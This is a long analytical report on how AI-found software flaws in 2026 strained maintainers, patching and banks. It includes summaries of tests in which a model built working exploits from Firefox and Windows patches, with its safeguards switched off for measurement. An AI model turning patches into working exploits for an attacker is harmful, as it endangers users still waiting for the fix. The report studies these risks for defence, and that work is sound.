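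wolfSSL fixed the flaw within two weeks. *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Anthropic's public page on the flaw, shows that Anthropic reported it on 26 March and wolfSSL responded the same day. wolfSSL released the fix in version 5.9.1 on 8 April, the day after the Glasswing launch. It fixed 22 CVEs in that release and thanked several groups, including Anthropic, for "many quality AI-assisted vulnerability reports".

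This is strong evidence that the model could find a serious flaw in well-regarded security software, because wolfSSL itself rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two weeks. But it is not an example of the outside review, because the page has no rating from a security firm and Anthropic credits its own security team with the triage.

### What the ledger can prove

Most findings had no such public trail in May. Anthropic listed many of them only as cryptographic hashes on a public ledger, as it had done in April for a handful of reports and exploits.

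Each hash on the ledger comes from a document with a fixed format. The document includes the project, the location and a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings so far.

Anthropic first publishes only the hash and a date. Once it has told the maintainers, it adds the finding's status and severity ratings. It names the project and the type of bug only when the disclosure period ends, and normally publishes the full document at the same time.

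If the document matches its hash, Anthropic could not have added a flaw that someone else has since discovered, or changed Claude's original rating from critical to medium after the maintainers disagreed. If a firm later revises its rating, the ledger shows both versions. The document contains a hash of the proof of concept instead of the file, so Anthropic can publish the description without releasing a working attack.

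Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in April that, as far as a reader could tell, the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Even after Anthropic releases a document, someone still has to test its claim. A hash also can't prove that Mythos Preview found the flaw, rather than a person or another model.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and states that this date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants independent proof of the date needs a copy of the ledger that someone saved at the time. Coopersmith's message is limited evidence of this kind, since it records that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries on 23 May but doesn't reproduce the hashes.

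That number also shows how much the ledger left out. Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* originally stated that a hash went online immediately after an outside firm validated a finding. But the firms had already confirmed 1,726 findings, more than the ledger had entries. The number of entries fits the dashboard's description much better. It said the ledger covered findings already reported to maintainers, of which there were 1,596. Most of the confirmed findings still waiting for disclosure, including many of the 827 serious ones, therefore seem to have had no public hash in May. If Anthropic publishes them later, the May ledger can't show that the company already had them then.

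Outsiders can't use the ledger to check the true-positive rate either, because a candidate that a firm rejected during triage would never have received an entry. To verify the 90.6%, they would need the 165 rejected findings as well as the 1,587 accepted ones. Anthropic does keep withdrawn entries visible, which prevents it from silently deleting a mistake once it has published the hash.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet complete the check, even for the wolfSSL certificate flaw. Anthropic revealed the finding on 2 June and published its analysis, but is withholding the original document because the document mentions other flaws that are still secret. The hash matters less here because wolfSSL's advisory and patch already confirm that the flaw existed.

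## 22 May 2026: the warning that patching cannot keep up

Anthropic saw the long queue of unpatched open-source flaws as a sign of a wider problem. It wrote that progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch the ones AI finds.

Anthropic argues that models like Mythos Preview make it much cheaper to find flaws and build exploits for them, but people still have to check the findings, write the patches and install them. It says many other companies will soon have equally capable models, and nobody, including Anthropic, has safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. It therefore expects software to be more exposed until developers use the same models to catch bugs before release.

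Others had already made parts of this argument. On 1 May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos is here*, published the day after the Glasswing launch, agreed that defenders would gain more than attackers in the long run but raised concerns about the transition, because fixing the code does not by itself fix the problem.

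A flaw that has sat unnoticed for 20 years becomes more dangerous if an attacker can find it, or if a patch reveals it before users have installed the update. It doesn't become more dangerous just because Anthropic finds it and tells only the maintainer. The warning therefore depends on what attackers can do with models like Claude Mythos Preview.

### From patch to exploit

Jim Reavis, chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, told TechTarget that as soon as a vendor releases a patch, attackers have a "complete blueprint" for an exploit. Anthropic published a test of this on 8 June. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave the company's models recent security patches and measured how many they could turn into attacks. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users haven't patched.)

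Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The work took about 12 hours, and the first exploit was ready in just under an hour. The median fix had been in Firefox's public source code for 19 days before Mozilla released it to users.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft keeps its source code secret. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel within six hours, at a cost of about $2,200. It built complete exploits for eight of them at a cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices. Xiao and colleagues calculated that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the patch.

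Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those and built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Companies that use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be postponing the wrong ones.

These results cover only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran only in the JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on scarce experts, so Anthropic's claim about cost is still well supported.

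### Work that still needs people

Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports. In Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026), she wrote that finding bugs had never been the hardest part. She described two bottlenecks, creating patches and installing them. Even when AI writes a fix, she argued, people have to review the testing to confirm it doesn't break anything else.

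Adam Shostack, who writes Shostack + Friends, also pointed to the human work in both the security firms' reviews and the patching. He thought the low number of patches was a bigger problem for AI-written software than for security. He wrote that if language models can be trusted to develop software, they ought to be writing patches that work, and "they're not".

The patch count alone can't support that conclusion, because a good patch also goes unused if the maintainer has no time to review it. More direct evidence comes from *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), an interview with a co-author of a study that measured how often AI-written security patches work. The interview's title states the result. If half of all such patches fail, a maintainer has to check every one.

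Reviewing also gets harder as patches accumulate. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a person can review one AI-written fix by hand, but that a hundred "create a comprehension problem", because maintainers no longer know why their code behaves as it does. It recommends sending each patch with an explanation for future maintainers.

Companies also have trouble keeping up with verification. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) describes a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery. Three in four security teams said their backlog had grown over the past year, and a large share of the new findings came from AI testing tools. Nearly half of the teams at large organisations closed or postponed findings without fully checking them. Of those teams, 57% said at least three quarters of the findings they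 did check were real, so they were probably setting aside real flaws.

However, the amount of human work per finding isn't fixed. In a trial by Microsoft and GitHub, an AI system reported 9,791 possible problems in six open-source projects. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, the companies removed duplicates and sorted the findings automatically before specialists checked them, and the maintainers received only 99 reports. Better organisation can help as well. Moussouris wrote that when reports to the video-call company Zoom surged in 2020, her firm helped it cut its caseload by 37% within weeks. (Luta Security sells this kind of help.)

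Patch installation was already getting slower before Mythos Preview existed. The median time to fully repair a flaw that attackers were known to use rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to CyberScoop. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that these data predate the surge in AI-assisted research. They support Anthropic's claim that installation is slow, but AI can't have caused the slowdown.

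### Who else has such models

In the May report, Anthropic said only that other companies would "soon" develop models as capable as Mythos Preview. Moussouris gave Anthropic's estimate as six to 18 months.

Publicly available models were already close behind Mythos Preview in some respects. When Xiao and colleagues switched off the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, the model triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 15 of the 21 Windows flaws, compared with 14 and 18 for Mythos Preview. It was much weaker at building exploits, producing two for Firefox and none for Windows. An attacker using the public version would also have to get past the safeguards.

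Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no effective safeguards. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, said researchers had used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of Mythos Preview's discoveries. The agency concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume that attackers would be many months behind the leading models.

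Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it if the researcher tells the model where to look, but a new patch also shows an attacker where to look. The prediction that such models would spread was therefore already partly true in May for finding flaws and studying patches, but less so for building complete exploits.

### Have attacks increased?

If exposure is growing, attackers should eventually exploit more flaws or exploit them sooner. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) looked for both changes in the first half of the year.

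VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited flaws, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVE records grew by 45% over the same period. About 200 newly published flaws came under attack within 31 days, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity also identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

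The median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack did get worse, falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The number of attacks in the first month barely changed, so the drop seems to have come mostly from flaws that attackers get to later.

Garrity concluded that the effect of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest". It was too early to expect much more, because the data end on 30 June, less than six weeks after Anthropic's warning, and evidence of an attack often appears months after a flaw becomes public. The figures also omit undetected attacks on flaws that are still secret.

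The number of published flaws rose much more clearly. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the model's announcement. Large developers usually publish a flaw when they have a patch for it, so this increase suggests they were fixing far more flaws than before. Their customers had far more updates to install as a result. At these companies, Moussouris's second bottleneck may matter more than the first.

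### Why maintainers had patched only 75 of 530

Anthropic gave three reasons why few of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported had been patched: it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period, Anthropic had probably missed some fixes, and maintainers were overloaded.

The reports were recent. In mid-June, VulnCheck calculated that only ten findings on Anthropic's ledger had passed the 90-day deadline and that 168 more would pass it within 30 days. The ledger had about 1,600 entries, so roughly nine in ten were less than 60 days old. On 22 May, maintainers had had those reports for less than about six weeks.

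Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without publishing an advisory, as they did for ten of the 75 patched flaws. Anthropic then has to find the patch itself, using Claude to search, and could miss it. Nobody knows how many patches Anthropic missed, but even if it missed as many as it found, maintainers would have fixed only 150 of the 530 flaws (28%), and 380 would still have been open.

Overload is harder to measure. Anthropic wrote that maintainers were facing a flood of poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere, and that some had asked it to slow down. Its own 1,596 reports, of all severities, went to 281 projects, an average of fewer than six each. But some projects may have received dozens, and even six can be a lot for a volunteer who has other reports to read.

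Moussouris wrote that the small share of patched reports, 6% across all severities, showed the bottleneck "hitting every organization". That goes too far, because the figure covers only open-source projects and most of the reports were only weeks old. (The share had risen to 12% by 2 November.)

The low number of fixes in May is probably due largely to how recent the reports were. But Anthropic wrote that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average held for all 530 flaws, maintainers should have fixed far more than 75 by then.

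### What an average of two weeks leaves out

Anthropic can measure the time to a patch only for flaws that have been patched. The average could therefore include only the 75 patched flaws, leaving out the 455 without a known patch, however long those had been waiting. Early in any such effort, the flaws already patched will be the ones that were quick to fix.

Suppose Anthropic sends 100 reports on the same day. After 60 days, maintainers have fixed 14 of them, in 14 days on average, so the average time to patch is two weeks. If they then fix the other 86 on day 90, the average becomes:

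(14 × 14 + 86 × 90) ÷ 100 ≈ 79 days

Nobody worked more slowly between the two calculations. The first one simply left out 86 of the flaws.

The research firm Cyentia shows the same problem with a sample of 1,000 vulnerabilities from company networks, of which 750 were closed and 250 were still open. The closed ones had taken an average of 70 days to close, with a median of 20. Counting the open ones as closed on the last day they were observed raised the average to 108 days, which was still too low because they would stay open longer.

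A better method, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, estimates the share of flaws still open after a given time. For each day, it compares the number of flaws fixed that day, *d*, with the number that were still open and under observation, *n*. The share still open after *t* days is the product of all the daily results:

S(t) = (1 − d₀/n₀) × (1 − d₁/n₁) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

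In Cyentia's sample, 10 of 1,000 flaws were fixed on day 0, which leaves 99% open. On day 1, 27 of the remaining 990 were fixed, which leaves 0.99 × (1 − 27/990), or 96.3%. A flaw still open when observation stopped counts in *n* until that day and then drops out, so the estimate includes the time it was known to be open without relying on a guess about when it will be fixed. About 36% of the flaws were still open after three months, which the median of 20 days does not show.

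Anthropic published no such curve for its reports. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* notes that an average based only on finished repairs can improve even while the dangerous flaws stay open, if people choose the easy fixes first.

A project can also fall behind while every repair takes exactly two weeks. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a project receives ten valid reports a month. Two volunteers work on it, and each needs two weeks per fix, so together they fix four flaws a month. The backlog grows by six a month:

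| End of month | Valid reports received | Flaws fixed | Flaws waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | 36 |

If no more reports arrived after the sixth month, the volunteers would need another nine months to clear the backlog of 36. If reports instead fell to four a month, the backlog would stay at 36.

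In this example, a fix takes two weeks from the day work on it starts, but longer from the day the report arrives. If the volunteers took reports in order, the last one they finished in month six would have arrived in month three, more than three months earlier. Anthropic didn't say when it started counting, so its average could measure how long the work takes, how long the quickest reports waited, or a mixture of the two.

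### Anthropic's advice and tools

Anthropic advised software developers to release security fixes more quickly, make updates as easy as possible to install, and be more persistent with users who keep running versions with known flaws. It advised network defenders, the people who protect an organisation's systems, to test and deploy patches faster.

It also recommended protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings, multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password) and detailed logs for spotting and investigating intruders. Anthropic acknowledged that none of this was new. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* gives similar advice, and also recommends patching internet-facing systems first and removing unused applications.

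One of the tools Anthropic offered was Claude Security, then in public beta for business customers. It scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and can propose fixes. Anthropic reported that in the three weeks since the tool's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had been used to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over 20 times the 97 open-source flaws that maintainers were known to have patched after Anthropic's reports.

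Anthropic attributed the difference mainly to who owns the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can assign an engineer to fix it the same day, while an open-source flaw usually has to go through coordinated disclosure and then wait for a volunteer. This is plausible, but Shostack objected that Anthropic gave the 2,100 figure without saying how many flaws the customers had found, so nobody can tell what share they fixed. Anthropic also didn't give severity ratings or say how many companies were involved, so the two totals are weak evidence of whether companies fix flaws faster than volunteers.

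Shostack also wondered whether Mythos Preview had found the 2,100 flaws. That is unlikely, since Claude Security ran on Opus 4.7 and its customers didn't generally have access to Mythos Preview.

Anthropic offered qualifying customers some of the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. These tools included reusable instructions for the model, a harness for scanning code and sorting the results, and a program that maps the parts of a codebase an attacker might target. A separate verification programme let security professionals use Anthropic's models without some of the usual restrictions. Cisco, one of the partners, had published a specification to help others build a system like its own.

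Most of these tools help people find and sort flaws, although Anthropic itself argued that finding them was no longer the hard part. The tools could reduce verification work but also add to maintainers' backlog of reports. Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, the open-source security project it had funded in April, to help maintainers process and triage reports. It also promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in the future.

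### Cloudflare's case against simply patching faster

Four days before Anthropic advised defenders to shorten their testing, Cloudflare had warned that skipping regression tests (checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work) tends to let through worse bugs than the ones the patch was meant to fix. It knew of more than one security team trying to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. A company whose regression tests take a day can meet that limit only by skipping them.

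Cloudflare preferred to make flaws harder to exploit, so that a delay in patching matters less. One way is to put a defence in front of an application to stop attacks from reaching the flaw. Another is to separate the parts of an application so that a break-in at one doesn't give access to the rest. Cloudflare did want one kind of fast deployment, the ability to send a tested fix everywhere the code runs at the same time.

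Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since it sells defences that sit in front of applications, but Shostack and Moussouris reached similar conclusions. Shostack recommended dividing systems into small parts with only the privileges they need, and admitted that this takes longer than patching. Moussouris wrote that "patch faster" doesn't work when the queue is ten times longer than last year. She advised companies to expose fewer systems to attack and to get better at detecting intruders between a patch's release and its installation. Xiao and colleagues also thought it would be more durable to prevent whole classes of bugs, for example by rewriting critical components in languages such as Rust.

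Organisations still need to patch quickly, because a defence in front of an application can fail and many older systems can't be redesigned soon. They can also speed up testing without doing less of it. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends automated regression tests so that organisations can install updates quickly and still have confidence in them.

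In November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cited them as a sign that the rush to patch was breaking systems. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, said that "unintended consequences of patching and configuration changes" were partly responsible for recent outages (International Business Times, *'Patchpocalypse'*, 2026). That fits Cloudflare's warning, but Arora didn't separate patches from configuration changes, and even a tested patch can cause an outage.

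## May and June 2026: maintainers ask for fewer reports

In the May report, Anthropic wrote that several maintainers had told it they were "severely capacity constrained", and that some had asked it to slow its disclosures because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic didn't name the maintainers or say how many had asked for this.

Several well-known maintainers described their workloads in public in 2026, but their statements don't show whether any of them had made this request.

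### From invented bugs to real ones

Maintainers had complained about AI-written reports for at least a year, at first because people submitted them without knowing whether the flaws existed. Anyone could ask a chatbot to find a vulnerability in a famous project and send off its answer within minutes. Some projects paid rewards for valid reports, which gave people a reason to submit unverified ones.

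In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said the kernel's security team was receiving about one "AI-hallucinated" report a week, and he thought other projects probably had it worse, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). The data-transfer program curl was one of the worst affected. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, permanently ended its paid rewards for reports in January 2026 because it was receiving so many poor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

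Within weeks the reports improved. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," Kroah-Hartman said in an interview published on 26 March (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*). He couldn't explain the change, but said the security teams of other major projects had noticed it too. Stenberg dated the change at curl to around March.

The shift is more likely to have come from models that anyone could use, such as Opus 4.6, than from Mythos Preview or similar programmes at OpenAI. Both maintainers had noticed it before Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April, and few people had access to Mythos Preview even after that. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), however, linked the shift to the launch of Mythos Preview and the OpenAI programmes.

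Better reports made more work for maintainers, who can close a false report once they recognise it but have to patch a real bug. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described checking each report's claim, judging its importance, writing a fix, working out when the bug had entered the code, writing an advisory, and discussing all of this with the finder and his own team. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg was already used to 50-hour weeks and was now working more than ever. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he thought he might soon have to cut them.

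On 17 May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, people on the list were spending their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

The security inbox at OpenSSL, an encryption library, went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, its team told Infosecurity Magazine in August. Anthropic probably sent few of these. Its dashboard listed only one public CVE record for OpenSSL in November, although the list leaves out flaws that are still private. It listed 13 for wolfSSL, whose maintainers had publicly thanked Anthropic and others for the quality of their reports. If most of the messages to OpenSSL came from other people,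 its maintainers would have had little relief if Anthropic had slowed down.

By then, Stenberg and Torvalds were complaining mostly about the number of reports and the duplicates among them. Anthropic had blamed the overload on the many poor AI-generated reports, which still existed, but that explanation was partly out of date.

### Five findings in curl

Stenberg also published one of the few detailed accounts of a maintainer's assessment of Mythos Preview's findings. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, whose security project Alpha-Omega handled the arrangements. Stenberg signed a contract and waited weeks, but never got access. Someone who already had access then offered to scan curl for him, and he accepted. He received the results on 6 May and described them on 11 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

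The scan covered 178,000 lines of code. Several agents read files in parallel, and the model rechecked each suspected flaw against the source code before recording it. The scan reported five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", a label that amused Stenberg because the model had confirmed them itself.

After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed only one of the five as a vulnerability. It rated the vulnerability low severity and planned to fix it in the release due in late June. It judged another finding to be an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because the library's documentation already describes the shortcomings they reported. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought these were explained very well and included barely any false positives.

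He concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model found more problems, or more advanced ones, than earlier AI tools had. But he added that it might do much better on other code, and that AI tools in general were significantly better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

The result is hard to generalise from because people had already searched curl so thoroughly. Its developers had used fuzzers and conventional analysers for years. In the previous eight to ten months, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The earlier tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, so the scan measured what Mythos Preview could add after them, which was not much. Stenberg expected that any project scanning its code with AI for the first time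 would find a huge number of flaws.

Curl still had other vulnerabilities to find. By late May it had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project, and at most one of them came from this scan. Mythos Preview missed the others, unless curl's developers had already fixed them in the version it read. A release planned for October was due to fix 22 more, including what Stenberg, in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called "a rather significant flaw". Curl was scanned only once, whereas Anthropic had made a thousand runs on OpenBSD, so repeated scans might have found some of these vulnerabilities.

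curl's result also differs sharply from the 90.6% of serious findings that Anthropic's reviewers had judged real. If each of the five had had a 90.6% chance of being real, the chance of at most one holding up would have been less than one in a thousand. The model may simply have done worse on such well-tested code. But the reviewers also counted real flaws that a project might decline to fix, so an outside firm might have accepted some of the findings that curl's team rejected after checking the documentation.

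### Maintainers who wanted everything

Other maintainers instead asked Anthropic to send all of its findings without waiting for anyone to check them. These requests led to some of the 1,129 direct reports. Anthropic didn't give the maintainers' reasons.

The outside firms' review was the slowest step before disclosure, so a project that skipped it could learn about its flaws sooner. Maintainers also know their own software. curl's team could dismiss three findings because it knew curl's documented behavior, which an outside reviewer might not have checked. Some projects can also test findings with little effort, as Mozilla did with the crashes it had asked for in bulk.

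Maintainers have to read all of the direct reports, though the model had rated only 175 of them high or critical. They therefore received more than six reports for each one rated that severe. That autumn, curl's maintainers confirmed five of 45 unchecked AI reports as vulnerabilities, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

In the same month that he described the pressure on his team, Stenberg still hoped that Mythos Preview and other models would scan curl "over and over until they truly stop finding new problems".

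### What a slower pace costs

Suppose Anthropic has 24 confirmed flaws in a project whose volunteers can fix four a month, and that four of the 24 are serious.

If Anthropic sends four reports a month, starting with the serious flaws, the volunteers fix those in the first month but don't hear about the last four flaws until the sixth month. If Anthropic instead sends all 24 at once and the volunteers take them in random order, they will on average have fixed only one serious flaw after six weeks. They could sort the reports first, but that takes time away from writing patches.

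The volunteers fix four flaws a month in both cases. Sending reports faster helps only if the volunteers can act on the early warning, for example by switching off a risky feature, finding extra help, or fixing several related flaws with one change.

The main drawback of the slower pace is that someone else could find the flaws in the meantime. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often find the same AI-discovered bug on the same day, so an attacker with similar tools could find it too. Flaws that Anthropic holds back also have no deadline, because the 90 days begin only when it reports them. On 22 May, Anthropic had yet to report 827 confirmed serious flaws. It has blamed such delays on its own limited capacity and that of the outside firms, so the maintainers' requests explain only part of the wait.

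This makes a slower pace much easier to defend for minor flaws than for serious ones. Anthropic's current policy exempts the most urgent flaws, those that attackers are already exploiting, from any agreed pace.

At a conference in May, Torvalds called AI-discovered bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*.

### Ways to reduce the load

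Ranking findings by severity is the easiest remedy, but it works only if the ratings are accurate. Help Net Security reported that Echo, the supply chain company, had compared the model's ratings of 27 published flaws with those of maintainers and independent scorers. Of the eight flaws the model had rated critical, only one kept that rating. The model had overstated the severity of 13 of the 27 flaws and understated it for one.

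One of the eight was in Temporal Server, which runs long multi-step jobs for other programs. The model described an attacker taking control of other users' jobs. Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 (low) because the attacker would need to already have a privileged internal credential. The model could not easily have learned from the source code how hard that credential is to get. Getting such facts from a maintainer before a scan would probably improve the ranking more than another look at the code.

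Sending a patch with each report addresses the reason Anthropic gave for the maintainers' requests. Torvalds told people who use AI to find bugs to "create a patch too", as Slashdot quoted him. Anthropic already tries to include a patch, and its policy is also to offer help with a version fit for release. But Stenberg found that AI-written patches usually didn't fix the problem completely. The finder can save the maintainer more time by testing the patch first, but the maintainer still has to decide whether the design suits the project.

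A third approach is to pay people to check the findings before maintainers see them. In the trial by Microsoft and GitHub, checking reduced thousands of findings to 99 private reports. But triage doesn't make the remaining flaws any faster to repair, which is the problem Wolf and Cochran (2026) raise in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Stenberg wanted companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could employ more developers to write patches as well as check reports. Some businesses instead pay someone other than the maintainers. In Athena, a coalition led by the software company Chainguard, members pool the flaws they find and Chainguard patches them privately. Infosecurity Magazine reports that members can use the repaired versions before the flaws become public. This arrangement spares volunteer maintainers some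 work if they later accept the patches, but users outside the coalition stay exposed for longer than its members.

Anthropic could also pause the 90-day clock for an overloaded project. If it sent all 24 flaws in the example at once, the volunteers would have fixed 12 by the deadline, and Anthropic could publish the other 12 without a patch. A pause would prevent that, although it would also remove the pressure on maintainers who could act but haven't, and users would wait longer to learn they were at risk. Agreeing on a pace in advance also protects the volunteers from the deadline, but it leaves them unaware of the flaws Anthropic hasn't sent.

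Anthropic's policy allows some flexibility but doesn't specifically provide for a pause when maintainers are overloaded. Under the shorter deadlines that begin in January 2027, the same volunteers would fix the four serious flaws within 30 days and two others within 45. The remaining 18 would still be unfixed at their deadline, so agreeing on a pace for reports will matter more than it did in May.

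The Linux developers instead moved reports of AI-discovered bugs into public view, and Torvalds called handling them on a private list "a waste of time for everybody involved", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Researchers can now see what others have already reported, but so can attackers, so this is reasonable only for bugs that attackers could easily find anyway.

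### Anthropic's arrangement with Alpha-Omega

In the May report, Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to support Alpha-Omega's work helping maintainers process and triage reports. The company didn't give a sum, name any projects or say how many people the partnership would pay for. It also didn't say whether the money was new or came from earlier donations.

On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF were to manage the money. Three weeks later, at the Glasswing launch, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to the same two organisations.

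Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* explains that the March money was meant to help critical projects use AI to find and fix exploitable flaws, with few false positives and little extra work for maintainers. Alpha-Omega hoped to give at least 10,000 projects access to advanced AI security tools before attackers had them, and to prepare at least 100,000 maintainers to use such tools. Divided equally among 10,000 projects, $12.5 million is $1,250 each, which would pay for very little of a developer's time, so the plan depends on shared tools and training.

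Alpha-Omega's earlier grants had paid for people more directly. Of the more than $7 million it spent in the previous year, over $3.5 million went to security engineers at major open-source foundations, and $1.25 million paid for more than 60 security audits, at about $20,000 each. Engineers at a foundation can help the projects it hosts, but curl does not belong to a foundation.

Kroah-Hartman supported the March grants but warned in the announcement that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem. He thought overworked maintainers needed OpenSSF's practical help with triage. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* argued in June that a strategy of finding and disclosing flaws would probably fail if nobody attended to the projects' ability to respond.

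In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. SecurityWeek reported that the fund consists of Claude credits. Credits can pay for a model to draft and test patches, but not for the developers Stenberg wanted to hire.

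## From May 2026: banks, regulators and the White House respond

Financial authorities began warning about Mythos Preview within days of its launch in April. They worried more about a flaw in software that many banks share than about a break-in at one bank.

### Why one flaw could affect many banks

Banks and payment systems depend on long chains of commercial and open-source software, as Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Financial institutions also often run the same or very similar technology, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. A flaw in a common library could therefore expose many institutions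 at once.

Payments also link the banks to each other. If an attack stops one bank from sending payments, a second bank doesn't receive money it needed for its own payments that afternoon and has to borrow or pay late. Borrowing is harder if several other banks have also stopped sending payments. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that an attack on several institutions could lead to payment disruption, cash shortages, forced sales of assets and a loss of confidence.

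Banks are also slow to change their systems. Some of these systems are old and were built with little thought for security. Regulators expect banks to test and assess each change, and customers expect payments to work all day.

The IMF thought banks had one advantage because specialised financial software is usually closed and so harder to attack than open-source code, but it expected that advantage to erode quickly.

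### A hypothetical flaw in a payments library

Suppose forty banks use a payments product that contains an open-source library for reading payment messages. A malformed message lets an attacker take over the program. (The times in this example are invented.)

The library's maintainers release a fix on day 0, a Monday. One of the banks searches its own code for the library and finds nothing, because the library is inside the supplier's product. EU rules require most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that the register may not list components further down the supply chain. The supplier builds the fix into its product and sends the banks an update on day 9.

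The bank assesses the risks of the flaw and the update. Testers install the update on a copy of the payment system and replay old payments, checking that each still goes to the right account for the right amount. They finish on day 17, a Thursday, and a committee approves the change. The bank allows changes to this system only on Saturday nights, when there are few payments, so it installs the update on day 19. If a test had failed on day 17 and the supplier had needed three days to correct the update, the bank would have missed that Saturday and waited until day 26.

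An attacker could be much faster. In Anthropic's June test, Mythos Preview turned a Firefox patch into an exploit in just under an hour. Someone who had an exploit for this library by day 1 could attack any of the forty banks for eight days before they had an update to install, and this bank for ten days after that.

The bank could use that time to block malformed messages before they reach the program, or cut the program off from other systems. It could also shorten its tests, but a bad update can stop payments just as an attack can. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the crashes cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

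A bank can rush one urgent fix through this process, but the ESRB expected many to arrive at once. Banks assess each flaw separately, so a large number of critical flaws would delay fixes for milder ones, several of which attackers might combine into a serious attack.

### Official warnings before and after 22 May

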